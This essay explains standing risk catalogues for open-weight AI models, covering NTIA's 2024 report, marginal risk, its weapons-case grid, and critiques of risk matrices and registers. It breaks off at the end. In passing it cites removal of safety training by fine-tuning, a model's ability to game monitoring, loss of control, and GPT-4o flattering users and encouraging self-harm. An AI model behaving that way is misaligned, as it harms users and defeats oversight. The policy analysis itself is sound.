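# Standing risk catalogues for open-weight AI models, including rare and social harms

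## What a standing risk catalogue is and why open weights call for one

A standing risk catalogue is a list of the ways open-weight AI models could cause harm and the warning signs of each. A responsible body keeps it up to date. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The parameters of a closed model stay with its developer, and users reach it only through a hosted service. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, proposed in July 2024 that the federal government maintain such a catalogue.

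NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) calls the catalogue a portfolio of risk cases and says it should include "unlikely risks and sociotechnical risks". NTIA wanted officials to write down specific ways future open-weight models might do damage. For each one, they would choose something to measure that changes before the damage occurs (a leading indicator), set the value at which the government should consider acting (a threshold), and list the possible responses. An appendix works through one case, about weapons, as a template. Crossing a threshold would only oblige the government to consider intervening.

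The study began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on models with widely available weights and report back. NTIA published its questions in February 2024 in the Federal Register notice *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) and received 332 comments. It then considered three policies: restrict the publication of weights, monitor the field and build the capacity to respond, or accept and even promote openness. NTIA chose monitoring because it found that the evidence justified neither imposing restrictions nor ruling them out for the future. In the fact sheet accompanying the report, NTIA (2024) limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems".

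Each rejected policy had arguments in its favor. Restriction might keep dangerous tools from people who could not build their own, but it would cut off much of the research that the government hoped would show how dangerous the models were, and other countries could still publish weights. A hands-off policy would burden developers least but leave officials with little knowledge of the risks as they grew. NTIA granted that monitoring would cost the government a good deal and could burden small companies. It also admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

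### What changes when the weights are public

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine what output it produces from a given input. Fine-tuning is further training on new data, such as text in a language the original developer neglected. It takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Other modifications need no new data, such as storing the weights at lower precision, deleting some of them, or merging several models into one.

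NTIA names three consequences of publishing weights. The first is that outsiders can customise the model in ways its developer never planned. This accounts for much of the value of openness and much of the danger, because the technique that adapts a model to a new language can also remove its safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, for less than $200 of computing.

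Developers also lose control over the model and can no longer see what people do with it. They cannot withdraw access or moderate use, and taking the file off a distribution site does not affect copies already downloaded. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. People can also run the model on private machines, which allows a hospital to process patient records without sending them to the developer, but also allows a fraudster to keep their use private. According to NTIA, however, large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a takedown request is more likely to work.

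A developer cannot undo the release of open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The developer of an open-weight model can still halt downloads to slow its spread, or publish a safer replacement that makes the old model obsolete sooner, as the UK AI Security Institute suggests in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that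 a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later, but can never reverse that step. Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

Early warning matters more for open weights than for a hosted model. Suppose a model proves useful for some crime, and investigators notice six months after launch. If the model is hosted, the developer can then block the use or withdraw the model, so the harm lasts about six months. Noticing a month sooner would have prevented about a month of it. If the weights are public, the crime continues after the discovery for as long as the copies remain useful. A warning the day before release could have prevented nearly all of that harm, far more than a warning the day after.

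This contrast between hosted and open models is slightly overstated. Safeguards on hosted models can also be removed. *MAIAM* also cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its developer's own fine-tuning service. And a warning that comes after an open model's release is still somewhat useful, because governments can control physical materials, and platforms can filter phishing emails or take down abusive images. But these defences take time to build, so anyone who wants them ready by release day needs the warning even earlier.

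Evidence of a model's risks tends to come late, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. NTIA feared that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a dangerous model had been built or released, so it was interested in leading indicators. The most obvious is what the best closed models can do today, since open-weight models tend to match them within months or years.

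### Marginal risk

Not every harm that involves an open-weight model counts against openness. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that releasing the weights adds to what closed models, other technology and earlier releases already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term in much the same way. NTIA turns it into three conditions, and a risk has to meet all of them:

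1. It is greater with widely available weights than with closed models of the same class.
2. It is greater than the risk from non-AI technology, and from AI models too small to fall under the executive order, for which NTIA used a floor of 10 billion parameters.
3. It comes from future releases, over and above the weights already in circulation.

Fake sexual images of a real person, made without that person's consent, meet the first condition. The developer of a closed image generator can refuse the prompt, although such refusals do sometimes fail. The fake images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a closed model. But a user with open weights can fine-tune the model on photographs of one classmate or colleague, and no developer can intervene.

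The risk clearly meets only part of the second condition. It clearly exceeds the risk from older technology, because a realistic fake used to take a lot of time and considerable skill with photo-editing software. But it does not clearly exceed the risk from small AI models. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator that people have fine-tuned for abusive imagery, has 860 million parameters, far below the size floor. Read literally, the condition would exclude one of the best-documented harms in NTIA's report. NTIA discussed the harm anyway and acknowledged that it was extrapolating from models outside its scope. The size floor came from the executive order and has little to do with how the harm works, so whoever keeps a catalogue would do better to drop it.

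On the third condition, a new generator no better than those in circulation poses little marginal risk, even when the total harm from such images is grave, because people who want them can already make them. A model that produced convincing video from a single photograph would add to the risk.

The idea of marginal risk owes much to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), whose paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* sets out six steps for assessing it. They judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for altered sexual images and low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities. The second judgement dates from February 2024 and rested on stated assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. When such assumptions stop holding,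 the estimate is no longer supported, which is a good reason to keep such estimates on a list that somebody revises. Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six.

Marginal-risk arguments are easy to abuse. NTIA warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. Small increases in risk can also add up to a large one even when each release looks acceptable on its own, a point Tse and colleagues take from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, a reviewer who looks only at the increment will miss the total increase.

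### How it differs from a taxonomy, a benchmark and an incident database

A taxonomy classifies kinds of harm. Kapoor and colleagues list seven kinds of misuse, from voice-cloning scams to biological weapons, and Tse and colleagues sort the risks of open weights into misuse and accidents. These lists help whoever maintains a catalogue check it for gaps. But an entry such as "non-consensual intimate imagery" doesn't specify what to measure or at what point to act.

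Benchmarks are standardised tests that give a model a score. A score for how realistic a model's generated faces look could be an indicator in a risk case, but someone would still have to decide what score is too high. Tests of a model also can't measure how many teenagers have an app built on it.

An incident database records past failures and misuse. It is valuable for tracking common harms, since a rising count of complaints is a sign of a problem. But it has no entries for a harm that has never happened, and with an open-weight model, the first may be recorded only after the developer has released the weights and can no longer withhold them.

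A standing risk catalogue most closely resembles the risk register used in ordinary risk management, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a repository of risks with their priorities, owners and mitigation plans. NTIA's risk cases also include measurable signs of risk and the level of each at which to consider acting.

### Why rare and social harms drop off such lists

A rare harm is unlikely in any one year but severe if it occurs. One example in NTIA's template is a lone malicious person who builds a weapon with step-by-step help from a model and uses it. In July 2024 the agency held that no existing model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than people could find on the internet. A list of only demonstrated marginal risks would have left this case out, but NTIA included it because later models might give more help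 than the internet does.

The demand for evidence tends to exclude rare harms, because there are few or no events to count. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method handles known risks and does not account for "unknown unknowns", and they set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Tse and colleagues (2026) similarly leave out systemic risks and loss of control, meaning AI systems that escape human oversight, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse. They promise to add both if such evidence appears.

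Leaving out loss of control is defensible in a developers' guide, particularly because the companion framework for frontier models in general sets limits on it, but it is a poor rule for a catalogue. NTIA also called the risk speculative, but described how open weights could affect it. Users can remove safeguards, then run the modified model with more permissions and in other settings than its developer intended. This describes a mechanism and does not prove harm. Still, an entry with one indicator and a distant threshold takes little work, and without it nobody is responsible for looking for the evidence that would justify adding it.

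Social harms are overlooked for other reasons. They arise from how people and institutions use a model as well as from its outputs, and the literature calls them sociotechnical. A slight bias against some group may do little damage in a model that drafts party invitations, but the same bias can keep people from buying homes when a bank uses a model to decide on loans. If the model's weights are open, the bank can remove any guardrails the developer added by fine-tuning it, and the developer will not know that the bank is a user.

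Laboratory tests of a model cannot reveal these harms in advance, because the harms depend on uses that nobody has chosen yet. NTIA recalls that early champions of the World Wide Web expected it to bring people together and did not foresee that it could also make them lonely. Testing a browser would not have revealed this. Reporting is also patchy, and people disagree about whether some effects are harms at all.

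## The parts of a risk case

Each risk case in NTIA's format pairs a scenario with leading indicators, thresholds and possible responses. Where officials have to weigh the risk against the benefits of openness, they should also track indicators of those benefits.

The scenario has to specify who does the harm and how. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to test. NTIA's weapons template is narrower. Its actor is inside the country, works alone or in a small team, and gets step-by-step help from a language model. NTIA treats skilled scientists who invent a new and more potent weapon, perhaps with a specialised biological design tool, as a separate case. The two cases need different tests because a chatbot's skill at coaching a beginner is poor evidence of what a design tool would do for an expert. One hazard therefore needs several cases. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling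 for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps a causal pathway for each of six risks, but acknowledges that each map shows only one scenario and omits other plausible ones.

An indicator is usable if someone can measure it and it changes before the harm occurs. NTIA's technical examples include the kinds of media a model can handle, the ability of AI agents to act on the outside world, and racial bias. Its social examples are how widely people have adopted a system and how easily they can get certain physical materials. Most of these are still only topics; racial bias, for example, becomes an indicator once someone has chosen a task, the groups to compare and a test.

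A threshold should be clear enough that two people with the same data would agree on whether a model had reached it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 0% on stating its risk tolerance even partly in numbers, because the framework used only the term "severe harm" and never defined it. Officials also need to set the threshold before they see the result. Once a popular model has crossed a threshold, its developer and everyone who has built on it have an incentive to argue that the threshold was too strict.

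Somebody must have the legal power to carry out the responses. NTIA mentions the Export Administration Act and new legislation as possible grounds for restricting weights, but it did not examine legal authority in detail, and it expected any restriction to need constitutional analysis. For discrimination, several enforcement agencies have said that their existing powers cover AI. A risk case about biased lending could therefore list an investigation as a response today, while the weapons case lists a restriction that might first need an act of Congress. The threshold should allow for that delay, since six months' warning is too short if passing a law takes two years.

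NTIA also wants officials to ask whether acting downstream would work better than acting on the weights. Better email filters, for example, may do more to stop phishing than any limit on models, and they don't restrict legitimate users.

Officials weigh benefits when they set the thresholds and again when they decide whether to act. NTIA would have the government consider intervening when the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. Suppose two open models give the same help to a weapon-maker, but a few dozen laboratories use one and thousands of hospitals run the other. Withdrawing the hospitals' model would sacrifice far more benefit, so the same reading on a weapons indicator could justify action on the laboratories' model but not on the hospitals'. The number of hospitals running a model would be a benefit indicator, but NTIA's template contains no indicators of this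 kind.

### NTIA's template

The template has two indicators, each with four levels. The level of expertise is the least specialised training a person would need to make the weapon using the model: a doctorate or higher, a master's degree, a bachelor's degree or a serious hobby, or none beyond that of an average adult. The level of access describes where that person could get the materials. From most to least restricted, the sources are a specialty supplier under heavy regulation, such as licensing of buyers and sellers; a specialty supplier under light regulation, such as purchase tracking; a specialty supplier with administrative hurdles but no legal restrictions; and a local shop or an internet search.

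NTIA crosses the two indicators in a grid and fills each cell with options, by number:

- 0: do nothing.
- 1: restrict open weights, and access to closed models, for specific classes of model.
- 2: restrict access to specific materials.
- 3: put security controls on the services through which customers fine-tune closed models, for certain kinds of data such as biological or chemical data.

| Source of materials | Average adult | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
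|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In NTIA's example, evaluators find that a person with a specialised master's degree could make a weapon using a language model and materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions. The table cell for this case is marked "1 or 2", which means the government should consider restricting either the relevant class of models or the materials.

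If only someone with a doctorate could do it, the cell to the right applies, and it omits option 1. NTIA gives no reasons for its entries, but the reason for this one is easy to infer. Far fewer people hold such a doctorate, and many of them could probably manage without the model, so restricting it would stop hardly anyone while taking it away from everybody. The materials are still on open sale, though, and controlling them would hinder every buyer, whatever help they have had. If the materials came instead from a heavily regulated supplier, two rows down from NTIA's example, the entry would be 0, presumably because licensing already limits access.

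NTIA's main text describes a threshold for each indicator, but in the grid the threshold for expertise depends on access to materials. If the materials are unrestricted by law, the government considers acting once someone with a doctorate could make the weapon. If they are lightly regulated, it waits until someone with a master's degree could, and if they are heavily regulated, until someone with a bachelor's degree could. Tying the expertise threshold to access is sensible, and a list of separate thresholds could not do it.

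Some cells are harder to defend. When an average adult could make the weapon but would need heavily regulated materials, the only entry is option 1, the most drastic of the four. Option 2 is probably missing because the materials are already tightly controlled, but nothing explains why option 3 is missing. One row up, where the materials are easier to get and the danger is greater, the agency may choose the milder controls on fine-tuning. NTIA offered the grid to illustrate the process and said it was not proposing particular thresholds or measures, so these cells are not policy mistakes. Still, whoever fills in a real grid should probably write down a reason for every entry.

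Deciding which column a model belongs in is harder than looking up a cell. NTIA suggests starting by red-teaming the best open and closed models, with testers trying to get dangerous help from them. Experts in the relevant weapon would then judge how much the model had added. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, red-teaming results can vary a great deal with the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Two competent teams could therefore place the same model in different columns. The report also warns that a team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low.

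The indicators can also change together. NTIA expects experts to check whether a model finds ways to use materials that are easier to buy. A model that did so might reduce the expertise needed and make materials easier to obtain at the same time. The case would then move diagonally across the grid, skipping the cells where officials had expected a first warning.

The grid also does not separate open models from closed ones, because its column heading refers to people whom "AI" enables. If a closed model is the first to put a weapon within a hobbyist's reach, that is a useful warning about later open models, but it is not yet a marginal risk of open weights. A working risk case would have to record whether an open or a closed model produced each reading.

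### What the grid leaves out

The grid does not include probabilities. "Can make a weapon" might mean that half of those who tried would succeed, or one in a thousand, and there is no estimate of how many would try. The grid also omits the number of victims, so a weapon that could kill three people leads to the same options as one that could kill thousands, unless evaluators keep separate cases for them, as NTIA says they may need to. There is no way to record uncertainty, so an expert who thinks that a master's degree is probably necessary, but that a bachelor's might be enough, still has to pick one column. The grid also has no place for benefits, although NTIA insists on weighing them.

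Other formats have places for some of this. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sorts likelihood into levels that each cover a tenfold range, with everyday comparisons to help assessors. The level from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, for example, includes the chance that a natural pregnancy produces triplets. The paper then combines likelihood with severity, which runs up to "globally catastrophic", to give a risk level from 0 to 9. A weapons case in that format would at least show whether the experts disagreed about the odds or the death toll.

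NTIA's grid has no box for probability, which is partly excusable because the estimates are hard to make. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, finds that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, which makes it difficult to use for setting thresholds or choosing between policies. Experts disagree about both the structure of the scenarios and the values to put into them, and estimating the probability of something that has never happened requires its own methods. Adding a box would not produce an estimate, but even an empty one would show the next official what is missing.

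### The case against risk matrices

Adding likelihood and severity would make the format more like a risk matrix, a coloured table with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a priority in each cell. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that such tables can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating.

Take the simplest matrix, with two bands on each axis. Put likelihood and severity on scales from 0 to 1 and cut both at 0.5. If both values are low, the rating is low. If one is high, the rating is medium, and if both are high, the rating is high. Define risk as likelihood times severity. Now compare two hazards:

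- A has likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.10. Its risk is 0.065, and the matrix rates it medium.
- B has likelihood 0.40 and severity 0.35. Its risk is 0.14, and the matrix rates it low.

B has more than twice the risk of A but gets the lower rating. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) sets out the general form of Cox's example, in which likelihood falls as severity rises so that the two always add up to a constant z. In the example, z is 0.75. The hazards rated low have likelihood and severity both between 0.25 and 0.5, so their risks lie between 0.125 and about 0.14. Every hazard rated medium has a risk below 0.125, so anyone who used this matrix to choose between a medium hazard and a low one would be wrong every time, which is worse than choosing at random.

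This happens because the matrix registers only whether each value crosses a threshold, while the risk depends on their product. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an everyday example from Cox. One fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the ten-pound leak arguably gets the higher rating because each spill is worse.

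Cox found that risk matrices perform worst when serious hazards are rarer than mild ones, which is often true of AI risks. Voice-cloning scams are common and each does limited damage, whereas a home-made weapon is unlikely but could kill many people. A catalogue that ranked all these risks with one matrix would be using it under those conditions. Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes less than 10%.

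Part of this criticism does not apply to NTIA's grid. Its cells contain options for action, so nobody has to rank a weapon against a scam. Both axes concern how many people could make the weapon, and neither measures severity. But the same kind of reversal can still happen. In an invented example, 10,000 people have the relevant doctorate and half of them could buy the materials from an unrestricted supplier. That makes 5,000 people, and the grid's option is to restrict the materials. In a second invented example, 200,000 people have at least the relevant master's degree, and one in 20 works for a firm licensed to buy a heavily regulated material. That makes 10,000 people, but the grid's option is to do nothing.

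Cox also asked what a consistent matrix would look like, and Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the answer. Cells with the top rating should always hold larger risks than cells with the bottom rating. As both factors rise gradually, the rating should not jump straight from bottom to top. Equal risks should get equal ratings, at least at the two extremes. Only one way of colouring a four-by-four matrix in three colours meets these modest conditions. Every cell in the lowest row and lowest column gets the bottom rating, the four cells in the opposite corner get the top rating, and the rest get the middle one.

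NTIA's grid fails by that standard, because four of the seven cells in its doctorate column and heavy-regulation row call for action. But the theorem assumes that the lowest band on each axis starts at zero, so the product of the two scores can be tiny anywhere in that band. That assumption doesn't fit NTIA's grid, because many people have doctorates and licensed buyers sometimes break the law. The grid's departure from Cox's pattern is therefore reasonable.

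Krisper would drop matrices and work with ranges and probability distributions. That advice suits a car manufacturer with failure records better than an agency assessing a weapon that nobody has yet made with a chatbot's help. Vatanpour and colleagues defend a more modest use of matrices. They plotted 12 infections that a blood transfusion could pass on, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. The more serious infections were rarer, with a correlation of −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's worst case were present. Yet no infection rated low carried a greater risk than one rated medium, although risks within the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. The ratings put risks in the wrong order only when the researchers added artificial data points. None of the real infections reached the high categories, so this was a limited test. The researchers concluded that a matrix should inform a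 decision but never be the sole basis for it.

The grid can also hold officials to earlier decisions, a use that has little to do with accurate ranking. If they agree in January that a certain reading calls for a look at controls on materials, they cannot quietly dismiss the same reading in June. They can still decide to do nothing, but they have to say why. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes a similar role for the matrix, which engineers usually set up early in a project as a coarse filter to show which problems deserve detailed study. The ministry would not let engineers rely on it alone for high-consequence problems. It points out that the risk can vary by a factor of 100 within one cell of a matrix whose bands go up in steps of ten.

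Fixing the grid beforehand can bias the estimates. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that assessors who know the grid may favour estimates that attract less scrutiny, whether they mean to or not. In NTIA's grid, for example, an assessor who writes "doctorate" instead of "master's degree" rules out restrictions on models. The temptation would be weaker if the people making the estimates had no part in choosing the response. The ministry's guidance also mentions splitting one accident into several so that each looks less risky, which is a real danger in a catalogue whose cases are narrow by design.

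On balance NTIA's grid is worth keeping for what it does within a single case, as long as nobody uses it to compare cases.

### Safety cases and risk registers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. A risk case instead concerns a danger that any number of models might pose, and it stays open even when no existing model comes near the threshold. An agency might respond to a worrying reading in a risk case by asking the developer of the next model for a safety case. However, a safety case is hard to write for an open-weight model because the developer cannot say in what context people will run the downloaded copies.

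Companies already use if-then commitments, which resemble risk cases: a developer promises in advance to take certain steps if a model reaches a certain capability. Unlike a risk case, an if-then commitment covers only steps the developer can take itself, such as improving its security or holding back a model. It can't cover licensing the sellers of a chemical, because a developer has no power to do that.

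A conventional risk register covers much of what NTIA left out. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that AI developers keep a continuously updated register and suggests the fields for each entry. The comparison below also includes a review date, as registers usually do.

| Field | Register entry | NTIA's risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood and impact | Yes, often combined in a risk level | No |
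| Owner | A named individual | "Responsible" agency, unnamed |
| Review date | Yes | No |
| Indicators | Yes | Yes, with a preference for leading ones |
| Thresholds | Sometimes | Yes |
| Responses | Plan with deadlines and resources | List of options |
| Progress of mitigation | Yes | No |

The missing owner and review date would be easy to add, and they may matter most. NTIA leaves real cases to subject-matter experts and says that existing agencies should take the lead in their own fields. But if a case about an unlikely harm has no named owner or review date, it can go unreviewed for years without anyone having failed to do their job.

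Likelihood and impact take more work. The UK's National Risk Register shows one way to record them roughly. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) explains that the register places the likelihood of a reasonable worst-case scenario in one of five bands, each five times higher than the last, from below 1 in 500 to above 125 in 500. An expert who would refuse to give an exact probability may be willing to choose a band. The paper also reports two experiments, with 2,699 people in all, in which a matrix was not always easier to understand than plain text. Readers did better when the labels grew in proportion to the quantities (1, 5, 25) than when they counted upwards.

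A register entry also gives the level of risk before and after mitigation. For open-weight models, the second figure may not last. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove a refusal that the developer trained into the model, which returns the risk to the first figure. A licence requirement for buying the materials, however, remains in force whatever happens to the model.

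## How risks are found and admitted to the list

A risk case begins with a scenario, which someone has to think of before anyone can choose indicators or a threshold. People who compile lists of AI risks find scenarios mainly by reviewing the literature, modelling threats, studying past incidents, asking experts and consulting the public. Each method overlooks different harms, so a catalogue that relies on only one method will have predictable gaps.

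### Where candidate risks come from

Many people have already written lists of AI risks, so a literature review is the obvious place to start. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) tried to collect them all in *The AI Risk Repository*. They found 17,288 records through database searches, reference lists and suggestions from experts. They screened 7,945 of these, stopping when machine-learning software indicated that the rest would probably add nothing relevant, and 43 documents qualified. Experts' recommendations had added another 31 by the end of 2025, and the March 2026 version of the paper reports 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

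In their review, Slattery and colleagues sorted the risks into 24 kinds. The average list covered eight of them, and the broadest covered 20. But a review can include only risks that people have already written about, and some get little attention. Harms that arise when several AI systems interact, for example, appeared in 7% of the lists. The team also read only works in English and left out those about a single industry or a single kind of risk. That scope suits a general review, but someone compiling a catalogue for open-weight models would want detailed studies of particular risks, such as how people make abusive images.

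Threat modelling, a method from computer security, can identify risks before any harm has happened. The analyst specifies an attacker and their resources, traces each step towards the harm, and asks which steps a model would make easier. Often the model helps with a step that is not the main obstacle. NTIA notes that anyone who wants a biological or chemical weapon must still physically produce the agent, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. It also cites researchers who doubt that the cost of writing disinformation is the main obstacle for propagandists, since a campaign succeeds only if it reaches people.

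Threat models tend to miss harms that nobody intends, such as a bank's lending model disadvantaging a minority. They also cannot show how often the misuse they describe will occur. NTIA reports that campaigners in India used open models to send voters personalised synthetic videos, which raised fears that the public could not distinguish them from real ones. Some accounts written after the election suggest that this fear did not come true, and that the technology mostly helped politicians address voters in the country's 22 official languages.

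Incident records show what people have done with AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which also maintains the repository, classifies reported incidents by their cause, the type and severity of the harm, the people affected and the alleged developer. Such records track common harms and can also reveal uses that no analyst had imagined. But a harm is recorded only if somebody notices it, connects it with AI and reports it.

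Incident records probably undercount harms from open-weight models. A company that hosts its own model can look for abuse. OpenAI, for example, told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers with links to foreign governments who were using ChatGPT. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, so investigators may never learn which model a criminal used. NTIA could say only that Llama 2 may have helped attackers to steal employees' login details. Anyone who compared incident counts for open and closed models might wrongly conclude that closed models do more harm.

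Experts can judge a danger that has left no record, so panels are especially useful for rare harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative asks experts which risks they expect to cause the most severe harm, both if current practice continues and if people take pragmatic steps to reduce the danger. The risks a panel misses depend on its members' expertise. A chemist may know which stage of a synthesis beginners fail at but not know how teenagers use image generators. NTIA wanted the government to bring in social scientists and legal scholars as well as technical specialists.

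Asking experts repeatedly may also bring diminishing returns. Half of the 44 documents that people recommended to Slattery and colleagues up to March 2025 met the criteria for the repository, but only nine of the next 78 did. The repository may already have held most of what these experts knew, or they may have become less careful about what they sent in.

Public consultation reaches people whom the organisers of an expert panel would not have thought to invite. NTIA invited written comments, held two public events, and based its findings largely on what it heard. One commenter worried that if people produced enough disinformation with AI, developers would later train new models on it, and the disinformation would persist for longer. This risk could plausibly be added to a list, and someone who models attackers might not have raised it.

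Many people who reply to a consultation have a stake in the outcome. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, told NTIA about the hackers as an example of what a company can do when it controls access. NTIA observed that the episode also suggests adversaries might use closed models even when open ones are available, which is less helpful to OpenAI's argument. People who suffer a harm may never hear that the government wants their views. For example, fake sexual images disproportionately affect women and teenagers, but few teenagers read the Federal Register, where NTIA published its request for comment.

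### What existing lists contain

Published lists differ partly because they were written for different purposes. Slattery and colleagues were building a reference work, and they classify each risk by its cause and by the kind of harm. The causal scheme records whether a person or an AI system brings the harm about, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. The other scheme has seven broad domains, which divide into the 24 kinds. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment, when the developer of an open-weight model can no longer withdraw it.

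The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced a fourth version that December, with nine more frameworks and about 200 more categories. The total of 1,725 categories is not a count of separate dangers, because the team extracted categories from each document in turn and different lists often describe the same danger in different words. Some terms are also ambiguous. "Privacy", for example, may refer to a model that leaks its training data or to a government that watches its citizens.

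Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026 to guide developers of open-weight models. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops such models. They list four misuse risks:

- Developers cannot see what people do with the model.
- Open weights lower the barriers for malicious actors. For the largest models these are mainly well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning such models takes substantial computing power and skill.
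- Users can strip out safeguards and share the result, so that one person's work puts an unsafe model in many hands.
- Nobody can enforce labels on AI-generated content, because users can remove whatever adds the label.

They add two accident risks. Fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safeguards. A flaw in a popular model also spreads to everything people build on it, while a fix reaches only those who choose to install it.

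Most of these six items are mechanisms, and none is a complete scenario. For example, "developers cannot see what people do" explains why a harm might go unnoticed but doesn't identify who is harmed. The MIT repository lists plenty of harms, but neither of its schemes records whether open weights make them worse. The two lists are therefore more useful together. Combining exposure to harmful content, from the repository, with the accidental erosion of safeguards, from Tse and colleagues, suggests a scenario that could be written up as a risk case, in which a school fine-tunes a chatbot on its own teaching materials and the chatbot ends up giving pupils advice on self-harm.

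The list by Tse and colleagues also fits poorly with their decision to leave out loss of control and systemic risks. They expect shared flaws to cause "correlated and cascading failures", which is close to what most people mean by a systemic risk. One flaw they mention is a model's ability to game monitoring after deployment, a central worry in discussions of loss of control.

Microsoft and NVIDIA published their taxonomy in October 2026 for organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the taxonomy has 30 risk types in five categories: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction, and bias. The companies keep it on GitHub, where anyone can propose changes. NVIDIA has since made it part of Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for testing models and reducing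 their risks, which it launched on 1 December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis also uses the taxonomy in an index that compares the safety of open and closed models.

| List | Who made it, and their interest | What it includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA, 2024 | A US Commerce Department agency that favours American leadership in AI | Weapons, cyberattacks, foreign military use, abusive imagery, deepfakes, disinformation, discrimination, effects on competition | No section on jobs or the environment |
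| Kapoor and colleagues, 2024 | Academics, with co-authors from Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and other organisations that publish or distribute open models or code | Seven kinds of deliberate misuse | Accidents, social harms without a malicious user, AI takeover |
| Slattery and colleagues, 2026 version | Researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and elsewhere, including one from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group | Seven domains and 24 kinds of harm, among them job quality, environmental damage and the welfare of AI systems | Likelihood, severity, and whether open weights matter |
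| Tse and colleagues, 2026 | A safety organisation and a company that releases open-weight models | Four misuse risks and two accident risks | Loss of control and systemic risks |
| Microsoft and NVIDIA, 2026 | Companies that sell cloud services, software and chips to people who run AI models | 30 risk types in five categories | No category for jobs or market concentration |

An author's interests help to explain the gaps in a list, though they don't make the list wrong. NTIA treats rival armies' use of American models as a risk and worldwide adoption of those models as a benefit. An agency in Brazil or Indonesia might instead list dependence on American models as a risk. NVIDIA sells the chips that run many open-weight models and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, expects to buy Hugging Face, which distributes them. NVIDIA's taxonomy with Microsoft has no category for the concentration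 of the AI market in a few companies.

The choice of categories matters more once a list becomes part of a test. A developer who wants to rank well in the Artificial Analysis index has a reason to work on the risks it measures but no comparable reason to look for others, so someone has to keep searching outside the list. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names specific systemic risks and also includes a procedure for finding more. A catalogue for open-weight models should include one too.

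### Deciding what to admit

These sources produce more candidates than anyone could monitor. Crossing the repository's 24 kinds of harm with the six items from Tse and colleagues gives 144 combinations, before anyone has specified who does what to whom. The keeper of a catalogue needs a test for choosing among them, and the framework of Kapoor and colleagues is the best available starting point. It asks an assessor to take six steps:

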